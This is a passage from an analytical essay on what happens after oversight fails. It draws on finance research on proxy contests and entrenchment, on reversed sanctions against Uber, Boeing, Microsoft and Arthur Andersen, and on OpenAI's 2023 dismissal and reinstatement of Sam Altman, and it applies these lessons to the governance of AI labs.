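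Safieddine and Titman (1999), in *Leverage and Corporate Performance*, followed companies for longer, using 573 failed takeover bids between 1982 and 1991. On average, the targets took on much more debt. Those with the largest increases cut investment, sold assets and reduced their staff, and their shares outperformed comparable ones over the next five years. Those with the smallest increases changed little. Safieddine and Titman argue that debt commits managers to improvements the bidder would have made, because managers who owe large repayments can't easily go back to their old habits once the bidder has gone. However, the companies chose how much to borrow, and managers who already planned to cut costs may have been more willing to take on debt. According to Fox (1998), in *Shares of Debt-Ridden Takeover Targets Perform Well*, investors reacted badly to the failure of these bids and underestimated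 the improvement that followed.

Vote-no campaigns had a surprisingly large effect for something with no legal force. *Do Boards Pay Attention when Institutional Investor Activists 'Just Vote No'?* (Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke, 2008) examined 112 campaigns between 1990 and 2003, mostly sponsored by public pension funds. Within a year, 25% of the targets had forced out their chief executive, compared with 7.5% of companies with similar sales and performance. One explanation cited in the paper, from the legal scholar Joseph Grundfest, is that directors act quickly after a large protest vote to avoid further embarrassment. The pension funds may also have picked companies whose boards were already losing patience with their chief executives, which matching on past performance would not reveal.

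Results depended on the subject of the complaint. Campaigns about performance or strategy led to a dismissal in 31% of cases, and half of the remaining companies made other strategic changes. Campaigns about general governance practices contributed little to the improvement in performance. Complaints about pay could work, at least where pay was clearly excessive. In *Shareholder Activism and CEO Pay*, Ertimur and colleagues examined 134 vote-no campaigns over pay between 1997 and 2007 and found that chief executives' pay fell by $7.3 million at such companies.

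More recent evidence suggests that some of these chief executives would have left soon anyway. In *Shareholder activism*, Fidrmuc, Gorrín and Zhao analysed 3,799 US campaigns of all kinds between 2006 and 2018, including successful ones. To separate the effect of a campaign from activists' choice of target, they used trades that mutual funds were expected to make because customers were adding or withdrawing money. Such trades affect which companies activists target but should not directly affect a chief executive's career. Targeted chief executives left sooner, but by the third year a similar share of the others had left too. Only hostile campaigns, such as those with a proxy contest or a lawsuit, did lasting damage to careers. They made up about 31% of the total.

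### What directors lose and what other boards learn

A proxy contest can hurt directors' careers even if they keep their seats. *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (Fos and Tsoutsoura, 2014) studied every US proxy contest between 1996 and 2010 and found that directors of targeted companies also lost seats on other companies' boards. *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests* (Fos, 2013), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the number of other seats these directors held fell by more than 30% over five years.

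Directors of badly run companies might lose seats on other companies' boards even without a contest, so the study compared directors on the same board. At many companies, only some directors are up for election each year, on a schedule fixed in advance. Directors who faced the vote lost an average of 0.65 outside seats, compared with 0.44 for those who didn't. The contest itself therefore caused some of the losses, perhaps because directors facing a vote also got more press coverage.

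The result is less clear for survivors. Directors whom shareholders voted out lost an average of 0.81 outside seats, while those who won lost 0.36, slightly fewer than colleagues who had never faced the vote. Winning may have restored their reputations, or shareholders may have re-elected the better directors. Some of the 0.36 is probably ordinary turnover. So the contest hurt directors as a group, but it is hard to say that it did much harm to those who won. Directors who ran the business as executives also lost fewer seats than independent directors.

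Other companies seem to learn from these contests through the directors they share. *Directors' career concerns* (Zhang, 2021) found that in the year after a proxy contest at one company, others that shared a director with it held less spare cash, paid more to shareholders, cut their chief executive's pay and manipulated their reported earnings less. The effect was stronger when the shared director was younger or was up for election, as one would expect if directors were protecting their careers. But the evidence covers successful contests as well as failed ones. According to a figure cited in a later summary of Zhang's research, activists won at least one board seat in 73% of contests in 2014, so many of these directors had seen a challenge succeed.

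### Whether the challenger can win next time

Leaders seem to respond to challenges they could lose and ignore the rest. *Not all threats are taken equally* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) estimates each company's chance of facing a proxy contest in a given year and the dissidents' chance of winning, then multiplies the two to measure how credible the threat was, much as the expected-cost formula multiplies *a* by *s*. Companies under a credible threat borrowed more, innovated more and made fewer acquisitions. Managers did not respond to other threats. If process costs were the main deterrent, the prospect of a contest should have changed managers' behavior even when the dissidents were likely to lose.

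Vote-no campaigns could hardly ever remove a director, but they worked mainly by getting the board to act, and the board could dismiss the chief executive whenever it wanted. Every other shareholder also learned from the campaign that a large investor was unhappy.

A challenger may need to fight back as well as stay. In *Hostile Resistance to Hedge Fund Activism*, Boyson and Pichler (2016) studied companies that resisted hedge funds demanding changes. When the fund did not fight back, these companies were 30% less likely to agree to its demands than companies that hadn't resisted, and their profitability was worse. When the fund responded with a lawsuit, a proxy contest or a bid of its own, they were only 16% less likely to agree, and their profitability was no different from that of the companies that hadn't resisted.

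In the 2016 summary, even funds that didn't fight back kept large stakes for a long time, which suggests that passive shareholders achieve little. Boyson and Pichler's 2019 published version reports that these funds left sooner, so their departure may explain part of the difference. Funds also fought back more often when large institutions owned more of the company, so they may have chosen the fights they were most likely to win.

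### Entrenchment

Threatened leaders can also make themselves harder to remove, which researchers call *entrenchment*. *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests* (Fos, 2017) covers all US proxy contests from 1994 to 2012. Before a contest, the target companies invested less and paid more to shareholders, and their managers became more entrenched. Fos interprets these changes as attempts to influence the chance of a contest. The changes evidently didn't prevent a contest at these companies, and the sample excludes any company where they did.

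Some leaders spend their own money to defend their positions. In August 2010 Leonard Riggio, the chairman of the bookseller Barnes & Noble, was facing re-election in a proxy contest. He used his options to buy 990,740 of its shares at $16.96 each, although they traded at no more than $15 that day. He paid at least $1.9 million above the market price for another 1.7% of the votes. Fos and Jiang (2016), in *Out-of-the-Money CEOs*, found that this was an extreme case of a common pattern. When a contest was approaching, chief executives used options to buy and keep shares about 60% more often, and to buy and sell them 80% less often. The effect was larger at companies that already had strong defences.

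The best-known defence is the *poison pill*. If any investor's stake passes a set threshold, all the other shareholders may buy new shares at a deep discount, which shrinks that investor's stake and lowers its value. Companies designed these plans to stop takeovers, usually with a threshold of 20%, but *The Rise of Anti-Activist Poison Pills* (Eldar, Kirmse and Wittry, 2023) shows that many now have thresholds of 10% or even 5%. Some also treat investors who act together as a single investor, so a challenger who looks for allies risks triggering the pill.

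Eldar and colleagues estimated the threat to each company by counting how often activist hedge funds viewed its official filings online. When views rose by one standard deviation, companies became 62% more likely to adopt a poison pill aimed at activists in the next quarter. Adopters were then 54% less likely to face a public campaign than companies without a pill whose filings had drawn similar attention, and their chief executives left less often. This is good evidence that leaders entrench themselves when they feel threatened. It doesn't show that surviving a challenge makes them do so, because many of the companies adopted their pills before any public challenge.

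Entrenchment doesn't always work, and it isn't always bad for the company. Pradeep Yadav, a finance professor, co-wrote a study of hostile bids which found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when they resisted in ways that seemed to go against shareholders' interests. Companies with poison pills against activist investors invested more and earned a higher return on their assets than companies without pills where hedge funds intervened. Eldar and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which used a pill to stop the investor Carl Icahn from increasing his stake and continued an expensive growth plan.

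Some older studies found little or no disciplinary effect. According to *Corporate Behavior After the Proxy Contest for Control*, companies tended to do better soon after a successful contest and worse after an unsuccessful one. Walsh and Kosnik (1993), in *Corporate Raiders and Their Disciplinary Role in the Market for Corporate Control*, compared the targets of corporate raiders with their closest competitors and a control group, and found evidence of discipline in only some of the targets and competitors. Neither result proves counter-deterrence, since a company can perform badly after a contest just because the fight was expensive and distracting.

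Leaders who survive might also remove the directors who opposed them. These studies provide little evidence on whether this happens, because the board was usually defending the managers. More than 80% of directors in Fos and Tsoutsoura's sample had left the targeted company's board within four years, but dissidents had voted some of them out, and the figures don't show why the others left.

### Differences at AI labs

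Investors challenge managers in order to make more money, and activist hedge funds typically want companies to invest less and pay shareholders more. At an AI lab, lower investment might slow the development of dangerous models. But safety research and delayed releases also cost money, and a manager who needs to please investors quickly may cut those first. By Safieddine and Titman's measures, companies that improved after a failed bid did so partly by employing fewer people. A leader who survives a shareholder revolt may therefore become more disciplined about spending but less cautious about safety.

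New challengers are also less likely to appear when the complaint is about safety. Investors can profit from fixing a badly managed company with a low share price, so another may buy a stake when the first bidder gives up. Hardly anyone can profit from making an AI lab more careful. If a safety-minded board loses, the next challenge will probably have to come from a regulator, a court, or a large customer worried about its own liability.

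A chief executive who defeats the board, as Altman did after his dismissal, may be able to insist that the directors responsible leave, whereas one who defeats a hedge fund can't dismiss the shareholders. If directors apply what they learn on one board to the next, as Zhang's results suggest, those directors may also be slower to confront a chief executive elsewhere.

A founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can't lose a proxy contest or a hostile bid. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a founder would ignore both. The founder could still be publicly embarrassed, but vote-no campaigns worked because boards responded by dismissing chief executives, and a controlling founder chooses the board.

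Many leading AI researchers could find work at a rival within days, so their threat to leave together can protect a chief executive much as a poison pill does, by making the company worth less to whoever removes the leader. Shareholders can fight a poison pill in court or vote out the directors who adopted it, but nobody can order employees to stay. The same threat could restrain a chief executive who owes their job to the staff, if enough employees care about safety and are willing to use the threat again, although those who own shares in the company have a financial reason not to use it.

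## Reversed sanctions at Uber, Boeing, Microsoft and Arthur Andersen

The defeats of regulators and prosecutors resemble failed oversight of AI companies more closely than the defeats of shareholders who challenge a chief executive. Those shareholders usually want higher profits, while regulators and prosecutors more often want a company to stop endangering or deceiving people. Transport for London twice refused Uber a licence, and US prosecutors brought cases against Boeing, Microsoft and Arthur Andersen. In all four cases, the main sanction was later undone.

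### Uber in London

Uber needs a licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to take bookings for its drivers. TfL gave it a five-year licence in 2012 but refused to renew it in September 2017. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, TfL objected to how Uber reported serious criminal offences and checked its drivers' backgrounds. Uber appealed and kept operating, as it was allowed to do until the court decided.

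In this kind of appeal, the magistrate decides whether the company is "fit and proper" to hold a licence as of the day of the hearing, so a company can win by reforming even if the regulator was right to refuse. By the time the court heard Uber's appeal in June 2018, TfL no longer opposed a licence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, granted one but criticized Uber's past conduct as "gung-ho", HuffPost UK's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London* reports. She limited the licence to 15 months because she thought the 18 months Uber had requested was too long. Uber also had to produce an independently verified progress report every six months, according to Rosehill's *Why Uber Got A 15 Month Licence To Run In London* (2018). Although it won, Uber had to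 pay £425,000 in costs.

The next judgment, by Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), describes what happened under that licence. A flaw in Uber's app let people put their own photos on other drivers' accounts. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people fraudulently used accounts this way for 14,788 trips. Twelve drivers worked without the necessary insurance during 2018, and in 2019 a court convicted Uber of the same insurance offences as in 2014. Uber also gave TfL the impression that it had solved the photo problem when it hadn't.

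Transport for London (TfL) granted Uber a two-month licence with 20 conditions in September 2019, then refused to renew it that November. In its announcement, *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, TfL acknowledged that Uber might make changes in time to satisfy a magistrate. Uber continued to operate under the 20 conditions during the appeal.

Uber made changes, and in September 2020 the court gave it an 18-month licence, again with conditions. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud but had not tried to conceal it. Uber hardly disputed TfL's account of the facts, and TfL never asked the judge to uphold its refusal, as Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test* points out. Uber again paid TfL's costs, this time £374,770.

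Uber's conduct seems to have improved between the two appeals. By the court's count, regulatory breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. But that last quarter was during Britain's first Covid lockdown, when far fewer people were travelling, and the judgment does not give breaches per trip. The count also starts after the first appeal, so it doesn't show whether Uber behaved better than it had before 2017.

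It is unclear how much the second refusal contributed to the improvement. Uber started its programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, nine months before that refusal but only months before its short licence ran out. Other changes came later. Consultants hired by TfL had found Uber's procedures for changing its software below standard, and Uber's UK chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, conceded that their report had sped up improvements. In 2020 two other consultancies, one working for TfL, confirmed that Uber had closed the gaps. TfL told Fortune (2020) that Uber had made a number of changes because of the November decision, but London's taxi drivers' association said Uber still could not be trusted to put safety above profit.

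Uber had little reason to feel vindicated, because each victory depended on admitting past failings and came with another deadline. In March 2022, TfL itself granted Uber a 30-month licence without a court case.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software. The FAA had relied on their statements when deciding how much training pilots needed.

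On the same day, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept certain promises, an arrangement called a *deferred prosecution agreement*. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. It also promised to run a company-wide programme to prevent and detect fraud.

Boeing's production quality was poor during those three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which eventually replaced the first deal, Boeing's own risk assessments repeatedly found between 2021 and 2023 that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft. Prosecutors say senior executives still gave priority to keeping planes moving through the factories.

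On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX flying from Portland, Oregon. Workers had removed the panel during production and had not properly reinstalled the bolts that held it. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the blowout to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and lists weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor. The FAA (2025) reported hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and a supplier's factory in Wichita, Kansas, between September 2023 and February 2024. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

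The agreement did have some effect. Prosecutors credited Boeing with strengthening its compliance department and training staff to be open with regulators, which addressed the misconduct in the original charge. But they said Boeing failed to extend its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing. Companies in the inspection studies also tended to respond only where the regulator had acted.

Prosecutors declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. The plea deal included three years of supervision by an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. According to OPB (2025), he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor and that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice.

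Fortune (2025) reports that the rejection worked in Boeing's favour. It left the company free to challenge the case against it, and Donald Trump returned to office while the two sides were renegotiating. By May 2025 prosecutors had given up on a guilty plea and agreed to drop the charge. In return, Boeing accepted several obligations:

- It would pay another $243.6 million penalty, bringing the total to the legal maximum.
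- It would pay another $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the crashes.
- It would spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, counting money spent since July 2024.
- It would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing, in place of the independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because the law did not let him refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He also called the prosecutors' fear of losing at trial "unserious", since they had a signed confession.

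Some of the families asked an appeals court to intervene, but it ruled against them in March 2026 and refused a rehearing in May. The case ended in June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The March ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026), confirmed that prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the new agreement. That agreement lasts two years, but prosecutors can extend it by up to a year or end it early. Boeing may doubt that they would bring the charge again, because they found that it had breached the first agreement and still did not obtain a conviction.

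Executives and directors have escaped punishment too. The only person prosecuted over MCAS was a technical pilot. His central defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him. In 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a lawsuit seeking to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

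The FAA has kept more direct control over Boeing than the prosecutors have. After the door-plug accident, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and the cap was still in force in September 2025, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). In November 2026, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new assembly line, Johnsson and Ostrower reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

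There is little evidence yet about Boeing's conduct since the dismissal. The worst findings about production date from 2021 to early 2024, when the charge was still pending, so they show that the first agreement restrained Boeing only weakly, but they can't show the effect of dropping the charge. In December 2026, quality problems at a factory in Wichita were delaying a planned increase in 737 MAX production, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language news report *مشكلات الجودة تؤخر زيادة إنتاج «بوينغ 737 ماكس»* (2026). This could mean that quality is still poor, or that Boeing now slows down when it finds a problem.

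### Microsoft

In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position, because programs written to run in a browser might one day work on any operating system. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows, limited how computer makers could promote Netscape's, and made deals with internet providers that kept Netscape out.

In December 1997 a federal judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to stop forcing computer makers to take its browser along with Windows, but an appeals court overturned the order in June 1998. By then the Justice Department and 20 states had filed a much larger antitrust case. Jackson found that Microsoft had broken the law, and in June 2000 he ordered it to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for everything else. He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed, and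 it never took effect.

The appeals court reversed the break-up order in June 2001, partly because Jackson had not held a proper hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists during the trial. It also rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize the browser market. But all seven judges upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. In September 2001 the Justice Department, by then under a new administration, announced that it would no longer seek a break-up.

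The remaining sanction was a settlement, which a new judge approved in November 2002 as a court order, or *consent decree*. Microsoft could not retaliate against computer makers that shipped rival software, and had to let them hide its browser and make another one the default. It also had to give rival developers technical information so that their software could work with Windows. Three outside experts monitored compliance and could inspect Microsoft's source code. The decree was due to expire in 2007, but Microsoft took so long to produce usable technical documents that parts of it lasted until May 2011.

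The decree's overseers disagreed about whether it had worked. In 2007 the Justice Department called it a success, citing competition from Firefox, Google and Apple. A group of states led by California replied that Microsoft's market power had not diminished and that the decree's main provisions had made little visible difference. Both could be right, since Windows still dominated personal computers while the most successful new competitors did business on the web.

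Oversight clearly restrained Microsoft at least once. In 2007, Microsoft agreed to change Windows Vista after Google complained that the operating system put its desktop search program at a disadvantage. Google could complain to officials who were already supervising Microsoft, so it did not have to persuade anyone to start a new case.

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues more broadly in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that scrutiny made Microsoft reluctant to crush Google and other young internet companies. Bill Gates said in 2019 that without the antitrust case, Microsoft would have beaten Google's Android to become the leading phone operating system. But Gates had an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit for a business failure. He also described the case mainly as a distraction, and distracting executives from a phone launch doesn't necessarily make them more careful about the law.

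In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for building its media player into Windows much as it had earlier done with its browser. In 2013 the Commission fined it another €561 million for breaking a promise to offer users a choice of browser, which millions of them had stopped receiving. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The American case apparently had not made Microsoft cautious everywhere, but neither fine shows that escaping the break-up made its behavior worse.

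### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that hid enormous debts. In June 2001, Andersen paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management. Four months later, in October, as US regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen staff started destroying Enron documents in large quantities. They stopped in November, after the SEC demanded Andersen's records.

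Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen as a firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August, because SEC rules bar convicted felons from that work. In October, the court sentenced it to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. Its worldwide revenue in 2001 had been about $9 billion.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. The trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict even if Andersen's staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and had not required a link between the shredding and any particular official proceeding. The justices did not find Andersen innocent. Prosecutors could have retried the firm but decided not to because so little of it was left. It had once employed about 28,000 people in the United States and by then had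 around 200, most of them dealing with lawsuits and winding up its affairs.

Winning the appeal did almost nothing for Andersen, because the legal process had already destroyed the firm. The political scientist Malcolm Feeley described the same problem on a much smaller scale in *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979). He studied a criminal court in New Haven and found that defendants often lost more by fighting a minor charge than by being convicted. But the prosecution was not the only cause of Andersen's collapse. Clients had begun to leave before the charge, and investors who had lost money on Enron were suing. An auditor is also unusually vulnerable to a loss of reputation, because it sells its word that a client's accounts are honest. Losing a reputation for caution would probably hurt a company that sells software or aircraft much less.

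Other accounting firms could conclude from the case that a criminal charge could finish them, but also that prosecutors, who now knew this too, might hesitate to bring one. Many lawyers and journalists believe that prosecutors did hesitate. In 2005 the Justice Department found that KPMG, another big accounting firm, had helped clients evade billions of dollars in tax. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which spared it a trial. Such agreements and similar deals, including ones that involve no charge, rose from a handful a year in the early 2000s to several dozen by 2007. Boeing's 2021 agreement was another deal of this kind.

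Prosecutors still charged large companies after the Arthur Andersen case. Siemens pleaded guilty to corporate crimes in 2008, BP in 2012, and the banks Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas in 2014, and all four stayed in business afterwards. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found that no listed company convicted between 2001 and 2010 had failed because of its conviction. That may be partly because prosecutors offered the companies most likely to collapse deals that avoided a conviction.

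The reversal also came too late to explain much of the change. The Justice Department revised its guidance on charging companies in January 2003, more than two years before the Supreme Court ruled. Prosecutors had become more cautious because Andersen's punishment was so severe, not because they had lost in court. They also still had a law to use after the ruling, since Congress had made it a crime in July 2002 to destroy documents to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun.

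Andersen's collapse may not have made the surviving firms honest. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it altered old audit files after its staff obtained stolen information about which audits inspectors planned to check. But nobody knows how often auditors would have tampered with records if Andersen had survived.

### Comparing the four

| Company | Conditions after the reversal | Could the overseer act again? | Did the ruling clear the conduct? |
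|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Short licences with reporting duties | Yes, whenever the licence came up for renewal | No, Uber largely accepted the regulator's facts |
| Boeing | A two-year agreement, which prosecutors can extend or end early | Prosecutors only if Boeing breaches it, the FAA at any time | No, and Boeing's admission stands |
| Microsoft | A court order, parts of which lasted until 2011 | Yes, through the court supervising the order | Only in part, since the main finding survived |
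| Arthur Andersen | None | In law yes, but hardly any of the firm was left | No, the error was in the jury instructions |

Without a control group, we cannot know how any of these companies would have behaved if the sanction had stood or the authority had never acted. New leadership, for example, might have changed their conduct anyway. Uber replaced its chief executive weeks before TfL's first refusal, Gates stepped down as Microsoft's chief executive five months before the break-up order, and Boeing changed chief executives in 2020 and again in 2024.

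These cases are also famous, which makes them atypical. Prosecutors and regulators had strong reasons to keep pursuing companies that the public was watching, and the companies could afford the best lawyers. When a regulator drops a case against an obscure company, there may be no later judgment describing what the company did next. Uber's conduct after its first victory is well documented largely because it soon had to apply for another licence.

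None of the four rulings fully cleared the company, so these cases can't show whether clearing a company weakens deterrence less than overturning a sanction on technical grounds. The rulings also differ from the insider-trading ruling in *Newman*, which made a whole class of conduct harder to punish. After 2001, for example, other technology companies could not assume that Microsoft's tactics were legal, because the appeals court had upheld the finding against those tactics.

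The surviving companies differed more in how much power their overseers still had. TfL could put pressure on Uber without proving a new offence, because Uber had to show that it deserved another licence. Microsoft's supervisors could respond to complaints while the decree lasted, but it took them years to get usable technical documents. Boeing's prosecutors must find a breach and then decide to go back to court, which they have already shown they would rather avoid. The FAA can simply withhold permission to build or deliver aircraft.

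That pattern suggests a reversal does less harm when the company soon needs something else from the same overseer. It fits the finding that managers respond to challengers who might win next time, though three companies are too few to establish it. Most AI developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a new model, so an authority that loses to one of them would usually have to start a new case to regain any influence.

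## OpenAI after its board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman

Few overseers have had as much legal power over a company as OpenAI's board had in 2023. It could dismiss the chief executive at any time, and investors could not vote the directors out. It dismissed Sam Altman that November, and he returned within five days. OpenAI has since disbanded two safety teams and lost several of the people who worried most about safety, but it has also gained a committee that can block a model's release. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, because the suit put most of the people involved under oath.

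### Five days in November

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the board's directors owed loyalty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reports.

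By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records sworn testimony from October 2025, in which Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He testified that after several directors left, he took his concerns to the three outside directors and, at their request, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

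Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other executives mentioned in them, and he testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted for the dismissal and announced it on 17 November, saying Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But more than 750 of them, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was ready to hire the rest. Many employees also had money at stake, because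 they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, a view he did not share. The directors also had a brief call with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the companies under Anthropic's leadership. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, supported Altman's return because she thought OpenAI might fall apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

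The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. Like the prosecutors who charged Arthur Andersen, it risked destroying the organization by using its main sanction. Once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, the directors could either give in or lose the company whose work they were supposed to oversee. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Musk's lawyer questioned at the trial whether OpenAI's board can really fire executives. The lawyer showed texts from the weekend after the dismissal between Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Bret Taylor, who soon became OpenAI's chair. OpenAI maintains that its board can fire executives.

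### Whether the dismissal was about safety

If the board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, his return is weak evidence on whether an AI company can act unsafely without consequences. OpenAI officially maintains that safety was not the reason. After Altman's return, two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

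According to the summary of WilmerHale's review, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It criticized them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

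Testimony in 2026 mostly supports the finding about trust. McCauley said the board was concerned about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE.

But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed risky releases. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need this review. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*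 reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors.

It is still unclear whether Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, as Musk's lawyer claimed. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid to testify, said no board should accept such conduct, but he was assuming the claim was true. Sutskever had cited the episode in his memo, yet he admitted under questioning that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Reports of Murati's testimony also differ on whether it had.

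WilmerHale's finding and this testimony can both be right. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but they relied on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was following its safety procedures, and they had stopped believing him. McCauley said they worried about this partly because the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

Readers of OpenAI's summary might conclude that the board dismissed Altman over a personality clash and that new directors corrected the mistake. The trial came two years later, and those who followed it might conclude instead that he kept his job after misleading colleagues about a safety check. People therefore had a long time to accept the more reassuring account first.

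### Safety teams, departures and testing times

Several changes after Altman's return look like counter-deterrence.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to keep very capable AI under human control, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had a new vision that better suited a new company. Later that year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without such work.

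OpenAI has continued to do safety research, however. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that other teams have taken over some of the disbanded teams' research. Without a comparable figure for 2023, it is hard to tell whether the share of staff working on safety has grown or shrunk. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the dismissal and has several thousand now, so 200 could be a smaller share. Headcount also doesn't show whether the work is the same, since someone who builds filters for ChatGPT and someone who studies how to control systems smarter than people would both count as safety staff.

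Departures are similarly ambiguous. Murati left in September 2024, and OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. But many executives without safety roles left too, and researchers in this field can raise billions of dollars for their own companies, as Sutskever and Murati did. OpenAI has also recruited from more cautious competitors. In February 2026 it hired someone from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, who is responsible for assessing severe risks.

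Sutskever and Murati both left within a year, and their departures probably mattered more than most because the 2023 board's concerns had come largely from them. Most of the directors they had confided in were gone too. Other executives could see that giving the board evidence against Altman had achieved nothing. This lowers *d*, the probability in the expected-cost formula that an overseer detects a problem. The anonymous whistleblower hotline that OpenAI created after the WilmerHale review should raise *d*, but it is of limited use if staff think the board can't act on their reports.

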